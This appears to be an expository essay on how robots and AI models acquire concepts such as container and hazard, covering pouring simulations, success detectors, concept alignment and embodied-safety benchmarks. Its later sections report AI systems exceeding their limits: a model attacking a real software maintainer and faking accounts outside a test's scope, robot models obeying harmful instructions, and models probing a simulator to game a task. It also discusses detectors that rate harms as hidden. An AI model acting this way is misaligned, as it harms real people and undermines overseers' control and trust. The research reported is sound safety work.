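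Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence found that robot data may have to come before human video. For *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, they recorded 14 hours of people doing four household tasks with cameras on their heads and wrists. They then trained an existing robot model on a mixture of human and robot recordings, treating people as another kind of robot with a tracked hand instead of a gripper. Each test involved something that only the human recordings contained. For example, the robot recordings showed eggs being put into cartons, but only the human recordings showed eggs being sorted by colour.

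| Task | Only the human recordings showed | Robot data only | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | The rule | 57% | 78% |

The human recordings helped only if the model had already trained on robot data from many places, tasks and kinds of robot. Without that, its internal states for human and robot recordings were completely separate. As the robot data became more varied, these states began to overlap, and the human recordings started to improve the robot's performance.

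In the usual version of the mixed view, a model watches first and acts a little afterwards. Kareer and colleagues' result suggests that broad experience with robot bodies can also make watching useful. This is closer to the order that Pezzulo and colleagues describe in people, who handle things before they learn about them from others. It also resembles the sticky-mittens studies, in which infants understood other people's reaching better after picking things up themselves. But the robot model did not start with action, since it began as a vision-language model trained on web data, and people had again chosen the recorded actions.

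### A robot that imagines pouring

None of these systems had to decide what a container is. Wu and Chirikjian (2020), in *Can I Pour into It?*, built a robot that did. They define an open container by what happens to it: somebody can pour something in from above, and most small movements will not spill it. The robot first scans an object from 24 positions with a depth camera and builds a three-dimensional model. In a physics simulator, it then drops particles the size of M&M's onto the model, tilts it by three degrees each way and pushes it sideways. Its score is the share of particles that stay inside:

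$$\Omega = \frac{N_{\text{in}}}{N_{\text{drop}}}$$

If any particles stay, the robot classifies the object as an open container. It then simulates 24 ways of pouring, chooses the one that should spill least, and pours real sweets.

The researchers used 11 objects to adjust the simulator and 130 others to test the robot. The robot agreed with the majority of human judges on 125 of them. It recognized every container, but also classified five objects as containers that most judges did not. Some of these had small hollows, and others had hollows that existed only in the imperfect scan. One was a spoon, on which the judges had split three to two. The errors also came partly from the rule that an object counted as a container if it held even one particle. Every container held a larger share of the particles than any non-container, so a slightly higher threshold would have separated the two groups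 without error.

Wu and Chirikjian compared their robot with AffordanceNet, an appearance classifier trained on 8,835 labelled photographs. On 51 objects of kinds the classifier was trained on, both methods identified every container correctly, so appearance was enough for familiar objects. The classifier could not be fairly tested on the rest, because the only open containers it was trained to recognize were cups, bowls and pans. The robot's simulation handled many other kinds of container, including a candlestick. Wu and Chirikjian also point out that a bowl with a hole in the bottom still looks like a bowl, so a method that relies on appearance would wrongly identify it as a container.

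The choice of particle also matters. A colander would hold M&M's, so this robot would presumably classify it as an open container, even though it can't hold soup. The simulator also doesn't represent soaking, so no number of simulated drops would reveal that the origami cup Wu and Chirikjian mention can hold sweets but not water.

Simulated pouring resembles action in an important way, because the robot sets what happens and observes the result. It therefore estimates what pouring would cause, instead of how often people pour into such things. But the result comes from equations for gravity, friction and collisions that people wrote. If they left something out, such as how water weakens paper, the simulated action can't correct the mistake, and the testing argument requires that the world be able to prove the robot wrong. Simulated pouring is therefore better described as reasoning from causal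 knowledge the robot already has. V-JEPA 2 does something similar when it predicts the results of its commands, except that it learned its physics from recordings.

The robot's success therefore counts against the idea that a learner must pour things to recognise a container. Real action still played a small part, roughly as much as we would expect on a mixed view, because the researchers adjusted the simulator until its results matched real pours into the 11 objects.

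### Failures of concept and failures of control

A single success rate doesn't distinguish failure to recognise a container from failure to pour into it. Wu and Chirikjian avoided much of this problem by scoring classification and pouring separately. Their robot poured without spilling into 54 of the 55 containers. The exception was a vase with a narrow opening, which it had classified correctly but scanned as a shallow dent. AffordanceNet recognised all 23 containers in its smaller test, but the robot using it spilled sweets when pouring into four of them. Some sweets bounced out of shallow pans because the classifier gave no suitable pouring height. Supplying the height from a scan reduced the four failures to two. In these cases, the object was correctly recognised as a container, but the robot lacked something it needed to pour into it successfully.

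V-JEPA 2's failures with cups and boxes were also mostly control errors. The easiest way to grasp the cup was to put one finger inside and one outside, so a slightly inaccurate movement missed the rim. The box could be held in more places, but the fingers had to open wide enough. Neither mistake suggests that the model misunderstood the objects.

The model had a different problem with cameras: when the robot's base was out of view, it could not reliably tell which way a command would move the arm. The researchers tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. This was a gap in the model's knowledge of its own body. More video of other robots would not show where this particular camera was, but a few test movements probably would, if the model could learn from them. This is one of the clearest cases in which a little acting should help.

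A robot sometimes fails a task because of a word in its instructions. Zholus and colleagues tested an existing model that takes written instructions. It picked up and placed objects in 53% of trials, which requires lifting them, but never succeeded when told to lift one. The researchers suspect that "lift" was rare in the model's training data. Someone who saw only the lifting result might wrongly conclude that the robot couldn't lift things or didn't understand what can be lifted.

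To tell such failures apart, researchers could ask the robot for its judgment before it moves, let it try the task, and then have a reliable controller or a person carry out the robot's plan. If the plan then succeeds, the robot's control was at fault. A wrong judgment about its own gripper is harder to classify, because the robot may understand containers but misjudge its grip.

### A test with matched data

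Suppose one robot chooses its own attempts to open jars and a second trains on complete recordings of them, a design modeled on Held and Hein's kitten experiment. If both robots start with the same model and train on the same data in the same order, they will end up the same, whichever of them did the moving. This comparison can't measure the value of acting, because choosing can help such a robot only by changing which attempts get into the data.

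A fair test would therefore compare ways of choosing which attempts a robot learns from. One group of robots would try the jars they were least sure about, and another would try jars at random. A third group would learn from the attempts of a robot with different gaps in its knowledge, and a fourth from those of a skilled person operating a robot by remote control. Every group would need the same kind of body, sensors, model and computing power. The researchers should match the number of attempts instead of the hours, since a robot may have hundreds of brief failures in the hour a person spends on smooth successes.

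They would also have to vary the passive training. In each group, some robots should start with video and others without it, as in You and colleagues' comparison. The robots without video would have to start from a model that had not already learned from footage. Another group should get the video and a written description of the gripper but make no attempts. If that group did as well as the rest, that would strongly support the passive-data view.

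The jars in the final test should be new to all the robots, and some should have wet or worn lids. The correct answers should come from physical trials, because people's marks assume a human hand. The action-required and mixed views both predict that robots that chose their own attempts would make fewer wrong judgements about these jars. If random attempts or a skilled person's recordings worked just as well, the robots would have needed data about their bodies, but not to choose the actions themselves.

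## What follows for goals stated in terms of containers, tools and hazards

A robot that correctly judges whether most objects can hold liquid might still serve soup in a colander. In a test, someone else chooses the objects. When the robot has a goal, it searches for an object itself and may settle on one of the few it misjudges.

A learned concept can become part of a goal as a word in an instruction, such as "put the soup in a container", which the robot has to apply for itself. Developers can also build the concept into a model that scores outcomes, for example by judging whether a photograph shows soup in a container. Or they can use it as a constraint that rules out any plan that leaves a hazard within the baby's reach. A planner with both a score and a constraint chooses the plan

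$$a^* = \arg\max_a S(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(a) < h$$

Here $S(a)$ is the expected success of plan $a$, $H(a)$ is its expected danger, and $h$ is the most danger allowed. If $S$ and $H$ are learned models, both will sometimes be wrong. The search favours plans for which $S$ is too high or $H$ is too low, because those plans look better than they are.

### Sixty-eight objects for the soup

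Suppose that a house contains 1,000 objects, of which 50 can hold hot soup. A detector is right about 98% of the suitable objects and 98% of the unsuitable ones. It flags 49 of the 50 suitable objects, but also 19 of the 950 unsuitable ones. If the robot picks a flagged object at random, the chance that it picks a bad one is

$$\frac{19}{49 + 19} \approx 28\%$$

The failure rate is much higher than 2% because most objects in a house can't hold soup. It would be even higher for an unusual job. If only five of the 1,000 objects could serve as the tool, about 80% of the flagged objects would be wrong.

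The mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because some unsuitable objects, such as socks, are easy to rule out. Suppose that 38 of the unsuitable objects are near misses, such as colanders, flowerpots with drainage holes and glasses that would crack. A detector that guessed on these but was right about everything else would also make about 19 mistakes. It would be 98% accurate on unsuitable objects overall but only about 50% accurate on the near misses, which a robot looking for a soup container will often encounter.

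Choosing the object with the highest score helps if the 19 mistakes all have low scores. But suppose that one unsuitable object in 1,000 fools the detector so thoroughly that it scores higher than any real container. In a cupboard with 20 unsuitable objects, the chance of meeting such an object is about 2%. In the whole house it is

$$1 - 0.999^{950} \approx 61\%$$

A robot that searched the whole house for the best score would therefore fail at least 61% of the time, which is worse than choosing a flagged object at random. It could also cause new errors, for instance by turning a colander until the camera can't see its holes.

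This is a reason to test concepts on cases near their boundaries. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) did this for hazards in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, with the first of Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks. They took yes-or-no safety questions and had a language model add a sentence that should reverse the answer. For example, handing someone a hot coffee is fine, but it becomes unsafe if the added sentence gives the person's age as two.

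For a constraint, the serious mistakes are the hazards that the detector misses. In a house with 50 hazards, a detector that catches 98% of them misses one, and one marble is enough to choke a baby. A planner that minimizes effort might also push the marble under the rug, where the detector would no longer register it.

### Judging success from a picture

Robotics researchers increasingly use vision-language models as success detectors. They give the model pictures of the scene and a question, such as whether the lid is on the jar, and use its answer as a reward or as a signal for the robot to stop. This saves them from writing a separate test for every task, but the model can judge only what the pictures show.

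*RoboUniverse-10K* (2026) contains a clear example of the problem. Two recent models controlled a simulated robot that had to put a lid on. GPT-6.2 Astra left the lid 6 mm off-centre and tilted by 5.6 degrees, which was outside the tolerance. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded, but the two results look almost identical. The simulator could measure the error because it records the exact position of every object. A camera in a kitchen has no such record, and a lid 6 mm out of place may leak.

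Damage can also be invisible in a picture. In another task, the robot had to press a button on a remote control. GPT-6.2 Astra never reached the button, while the other leading models pushed it beyond its 3.5 mm of travel with up to 138 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a 14 kg object. A photograph taken afterwards might show nothing wrong with the remote.

A robot might also get a good score without doing the task. In *RoboUniverse-10K*, weaker models tried to get around the task in 11.4% of their attempts, for example by probing the simulator's software. None of them obtained hidden information, and they succeeded in only 5 of those 304 attempts. The leading models tried this in 0.1% of their attempts. These results are reassuring, but the benchmark measured success inside the simulator, and a detector that judges photographs might be easier to fool, even by accident.

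### When people and machines understand a situation differently

A robot could also learn goals by watching what people choose. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by asking which rewards would explain someone's behaviour. If $R$ is a possible set of rewards and $\zeta$ is the path that a person took, then

$$P(R \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R)\,P(R)$$

The usual version assumes that the person knows how the world works and plans nearly perfectly. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how this assumption can lead a machine to infer the wrong values. In the paper's example, Alice prefers getting coffee at a bakery to getting it at a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't know this, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer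 who assumed that she knew would conclude that she preferred fast food.

The proposed solution is to infer her rewards and her understanding of the situation together. If $\tilde{T}$ is what she believes her actions will lead to, the calculation becomes

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T})$$

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much the machine could lose by ignoring her beliefs:

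$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

$T$ is what actions actually lead to from each state $s$, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward available in one step, and $\gamma$ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The last term measures the largest error in the person's beliefs, on a scale from 0 to 2. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, $R_{\max}$ is 1, and her beliefs are wrong by one percentage point (a value of 0.02), the machine can lose at most 1.8. If she is certain that an open door is locked, the limit rises to 180. But nobody's total reward can exceed 10 with these numbers, so the formula gives no useful limit on the loss from a mistake as large as Alice's. It doesn't rule out a serious loss, but it doesn't show that one will occur either.

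The researchers' simulations show that inferring people's beliefs can help a machine identify their goals. They used three small maps, on which some simulated people didn't realise that they could walk through certain squares. One of these people reached their preferred goal on only one map, because the other two required such a shortcut. The standard method concluded with confidence that this person preferred the other goal, while the method that also inferred beliefs got it right. When 100 human participants watched the same paths, 70% answered this case correctly, and at least 98% answered each of the other three cases correctly. However, the researchers had told the participants that some people might not notice the shortcuts, and had told the machine which belief might be wrong, whereas in a real kitchen someone might have overlooked any of a great many things.

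A robot that infers what people want from what they do can get it wrong if the person hasn't noticed something or the robot misunderstands what an object can do. If a parent walks past a marble because she hasn't seen it, a robot that assumes she knows what is on the floor may infer that she doesn't mind marbles. If a robot wrongly believes that colanders hold soup, it may conclude that people avoid serving soup in them because they dislike the look, and use one when the bowls are dirty.

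In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) add that people and machines can use the same word for different concepts. They cite an image classifier that learned to label snowy backgrounds as "wolf" because its pictures of wolves had snow in them. They also note that young children think a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult who disagree about this may struggle to share juice fairly, even though both want a fair share.

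These examples support the claim that machines need to know how people understand a situation, but not that machines must understand it the same way. The method that succeeded in the simulations kept an accurate map and a second map of what the person believed. Similarly, a household robot could know that a glass jar is heatproof while recognising that its owner thinks the jar will crack. It could learn a lot about such beliefs from text, because people often write about what they thought would happen.

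### Would different learners arrive at the same concepts?

If most capable learners end up with similar concepts, misunderstandings of this kind should become less common as models improve. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide variety of learners will converge on many of the same abstractions, because the world makes those abstractions useful. An abstraction here is a summary that leaves out detail but keeps what is useful for prediction, as "full" does for a jar.

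*Abstractions are not Natural*, a LessWrong essay, argues that learners converge on the same concepts mostly because they are similar to each other. A learner with a black-and-white camera won't form a concept of blue. Honeybees recognise dances that show where to find nectar, but people needed years of study to understand those dances because people don't use them to find food.

The essay isolates the effect of goals with a game on a six-by-six grid of black or white squares. One player earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. Another earns points for making the outer rim white and the middle black. Both see the same grid, have the same moves and must use short programs. The first player needs the concepts of top and bottom, and the second needs rim and middle.

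One commenter below the essay defends the hypothesis by limiting it to learners with fairly general abilities. A specialised player may need only a few of the available concepts, but one that pursues many goals will eventually need most of them unless it uses vast amounts of computing power or data. People can't see infrared light, for example, but they found the concept useful once their science was advanced enough. The commenter accepts that the hypothesis would be false if general learners with different goals failed to converge. Another commenter puts both players on one board. Each must then predict the other's moves, so the first player has a reason to learn about the rim even though it earns no points there.

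Similarly, a household robot with a suction cup may have little use for the concept of a handle when it picks up mugs. But the people around it reach for handles, so it needs the concept to predict what they will do and to leave mugs where they can pick them up. It could learn the concept by watching people use handles.

"Container" is a good candidate for convergence because whether something is full or empty matters for many goals. "Hazard" is a weaker candidate because it depends on who might be hurt. General learners may all form a concept of harm and still disagree about whether a marble is a hazard if their goals involve protecting different people.

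Convergence would leave another problem unsolved, which Wentworth describes in *The Pointers Problem*. People's values mostly concern things they infer rather than observe, such as whether another person is happy. Suppose an AI tries to learn someone's values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank those worlds. If one world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, she will rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. If she gives low rankings to worlds where news reports show mass graves, the AI may learn that she prefers genocides to go unreported.

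A success detector that learned from people's ratings of photographs could make the same mistake with the marble under the rug. The parent wants the baby to be safe, but her ratings record only whether the floor looks safe. The robot may even have an accurate concept of a hazard and use it to predict where the baby will get hurt, while its goal refers to the ratings.

Wentworth adds that it may be unclear what a goal should refer to, because people's beliefs can be wrong. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, although there are no ghosts. An AI that adopts a person's picture of the world also adopts its mistakes, but the thing she cares about may not exist in a more accurate one. Hazards are an easier case. A parent who wrongly thinks that a houseplant is poisonous, and doesn't know that button batteries are dangerous, presumably wants the floor free of whatever would actually hurt the baby,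 so the robot can use its own knowledge of batteries. It might still move the plant if she asked, since that takes little effort and she may not trust its judgement.

### Dangerous to whom?

Goals often leave out whose body matters. "Keep the floor free of hazards" could mean hazards to the baby, to an adult who may slip on a marble, or to the robot, whose wheels may jam. When a woman with arthritis asks for a tool to open a jar, it has to suit her hands if she will use it, and the robot's gripper if the robot will.

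*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) tests danger to people and the robot's limits separately in ASIMOV-2.0. Its questions about people draw on injury reports from American hospitals. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the robot could alert her. The model has to identify the most likely injury and its severity, then judge how the robot's action would change the risk. Five people answered each question, and the researchers discarded questions where the five answers differed too much.

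The table gives results for the leading models of September 2025, which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

| What the models had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Identify the likely injury from a written scene | 92.3% correct on average |
| Judge whether the injury would be severe | 88.7% correct on average |
| Judge how an action would affect the risk | 74% correct for the best models |
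| Judge how severe an injury would be after the action | 66% correct for the best models |

Models did better at recognising a danger than at predicting what an action would do about it. That fits the causal argument about what observation leaves out, although the prediction task also takes an extra step of reasoning. They also did worse with generated videos than with text, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. This gap matters for robots, because a robot would see a child with a pill in his mouth, not read a description of the scene.

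In Jindal and colleagues' tests of the robot's own limits, each prompt stated a rule, such as that one arm can lift 10 kg and both together can lift 20 kg, and asked the model to point to suitable objects in a picture. Models broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases, most often rules about the gripper's shape and type. Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez, by contrast, found that similar models seldom claimed that a robot could do something it couldn't. The results may differ because Jindal and colleagues designed their pictures to induce mistakes and counted pointing to a single unsuitable object as breaking the rule. Describing the robot's body in the prompt therefore doesn't ensure that a model will apply the description to difficult objects.

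All these models are more than a year old. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests whether people can trick a robot's model into unsafe behaviour. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the time. This result doesn't show whether the earlier weaknesses remain, because a model could resist tricks and still fail to notice a marble that nobody has mentioned. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers hazards more directly, with 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 about a longer sequence of events. Cui, Zhao and colleagues built it because existing tests relied too heavily on following rules and on yes-or-no judgements.

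### From answering questions to controlling a robot

Other recent studies compare what models answer in text with what they do when they control a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five current Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always chose a safe action when they read a description of the situation. But when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so this rate doesn't estimate how often it would happen in a home.

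Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute many of the failures to models misunderstanding their surroundings. A model may have learned that toddlers shouldn't have knives but fail to recognize that the person in front of the robot is a toddler. Something similar may have happened in *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a real robot arm. When asked to wipe an object with a wet tissue, it wiped a bare computer memory module. When asked to carry a cup of water across the table, it carried the cup over another bare module. Both instructions sounded harmless, and only the scene revealed the danger, though each task had only one trial.

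When a model carries out an instruction that is itself dangerous, misunderstanding the scene is a less likely explanation. In September 2026, the RoboHarm benchmark tested three AI systems on five hazardous tasks using real robot arms. The systems explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task, according to *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026). *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compares several models in text, in simulation and on a real robot, and concludes that refusal does not carry over to robot control. Having a concept of harm evidently doesn't guarantee that a model's actions will depend on it.

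### Knowing that an action is harmful and doing it anyway

The most detailed evidence on this point comes from software. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The test was supposed to affect only a simulated network, but the model had access to the internet. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 runs.

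AISI published its analysis in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers simulated the moment before the attack and edited the summary that Mythos 5 used to keep track of its work, to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

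After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But when left to continue the task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested this way often attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm. The result depended partly on the question, because only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when asked simply whether the maintainer was real.

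The researchers also ran 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. Newer Claude models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, so they may not have become safer in general. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is also harder to interpret because it usually reasoned that the results it received were fabricated.

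One possible explanation is that the models never applied the concept of harm. When models attacked in the recreated incident, their written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. This resembles the earlier finding that models fail to think of uses for objects that they can describe when asked. A reminder might help in such cases.

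A reminder would help less if the model finds reasons to think the concept doesn't apply. Mythos 5 often concluded, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. The clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found all favoured continuing the attack. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from training that favours completing tasks, though they describe their evidence for that cause as indirect.

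If they are right, the view that these concepts require action needs a qualification. An agent that learns by acting and is rewarded for success may acquire more accurate concepts, but it may also learn to ignore them when they interfere with the task. For example, a household robot might correctly identify a marble as a hazard but leave it on the floor, reasoning that the baby is probably asleep.

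Researchers therefore need to measure recognition and behaviour separately. *SayDo* (2026) does this for robots, testing six models on eleven simulated tasks with hazards such as mixing bleach and acid. It records each model's actions and uses a language model to check whether the tested model noticed the hazard. Better perception or more examples may help a model that missed the hazard, but probably won't help one that noticed it and carried on.

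### Examples, trials, simulations and questions

Mistakes in the concept itself have several possible remedies. The table compares them for the household robot.

| Remedy | What it could correct | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| More examples of use | Taking a colander for a soup bowl | Objects unlike those in the examples |
| Trials with the robot's own body | Choosing a jar whose lid its gripper can't turn | Anything too dangerous to try |
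| Simulation | Plans that would spill soup or let a marble reach the baby | Effects that the simulator leaves out, such as paper going soft |
| Asking people | Serving soup in a clean watering can | Dangers that people don't know about or can't see |

A few well-chosen examples can help a lot. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 pictures with rules about the robot's body. The examples showed it how to list the objects in a picture, check each one against the rule and only then answer. Further training penalised it for pointing to forbidden objects. It then broke the rules less often than any of the leading models they had tested. But the examples came from the same process as the test, so the improvement may be smaller in a real kitchen. *EmbodiSafety* includes 40,000 training examples for hazards.

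A trial is most useful when its errors are unrelated to those of the detector. Suppose that the robot checks each of its 68 flagged objects with a second test that is also right 98% of the time. If the two tests make independent mistakes, about 48 suitable objects and 0.4 unsuitable ones will pass both, and the chance of a bad choice falls from 28% to

$$\frac{19 \times 0.02}{49 \times 0.98 + 19 \times 0.02} \approx 0.8\%$$

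A second detector trained on similar photographs would probably misclassify the same colander. Pouring in cold water is a better check because it doesn't depend on how the object looks. Cold water would reveal a leak but not whether a glass would crack when filled with hot soup, so the robot would still need warnings from text or a trial with hot water in the sink.

Simulation can provide many trials with few resources, and it is a safer way to learn about hazards. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a language model practises each task five times with a simulated humanoid. The model keeps only the notes and code it wrote, then is tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. A household robot could prepare in the same way, then use a few real trials to check for what the simulator left out.

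Only people can settle some questions, such as whether they would mind soup in a watering can. Rane and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper that people keep adjusting their concepts to one another as they talk and work together, and that machines should be able to do the same. Asking about every object would be tiresome, so a robot should save its questions for borderline cases and those where its tests disagree. Wentworth's objection also applies here. If the robot asks whether a plan is safe, the answer will be only as good as the person's knowledge of what the plan would do. So "May I leave this battery on the low shelf?" is less useful than a question that also explains what happens if a baby swallows the battery.

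None of these remedies is enough for a model that recognises a hazard and proceeds anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend building test environments in which a model couldn't cause harm even if it tried, and monitoring what it does. In a home, developers could limit the force of the robot's arm and prevent the robot from opening the knife drawer when the baby is in the room. The force limit works whether or not the robot understands hazards, but the drawer rule still requires the robot or another system to recognise the baby.
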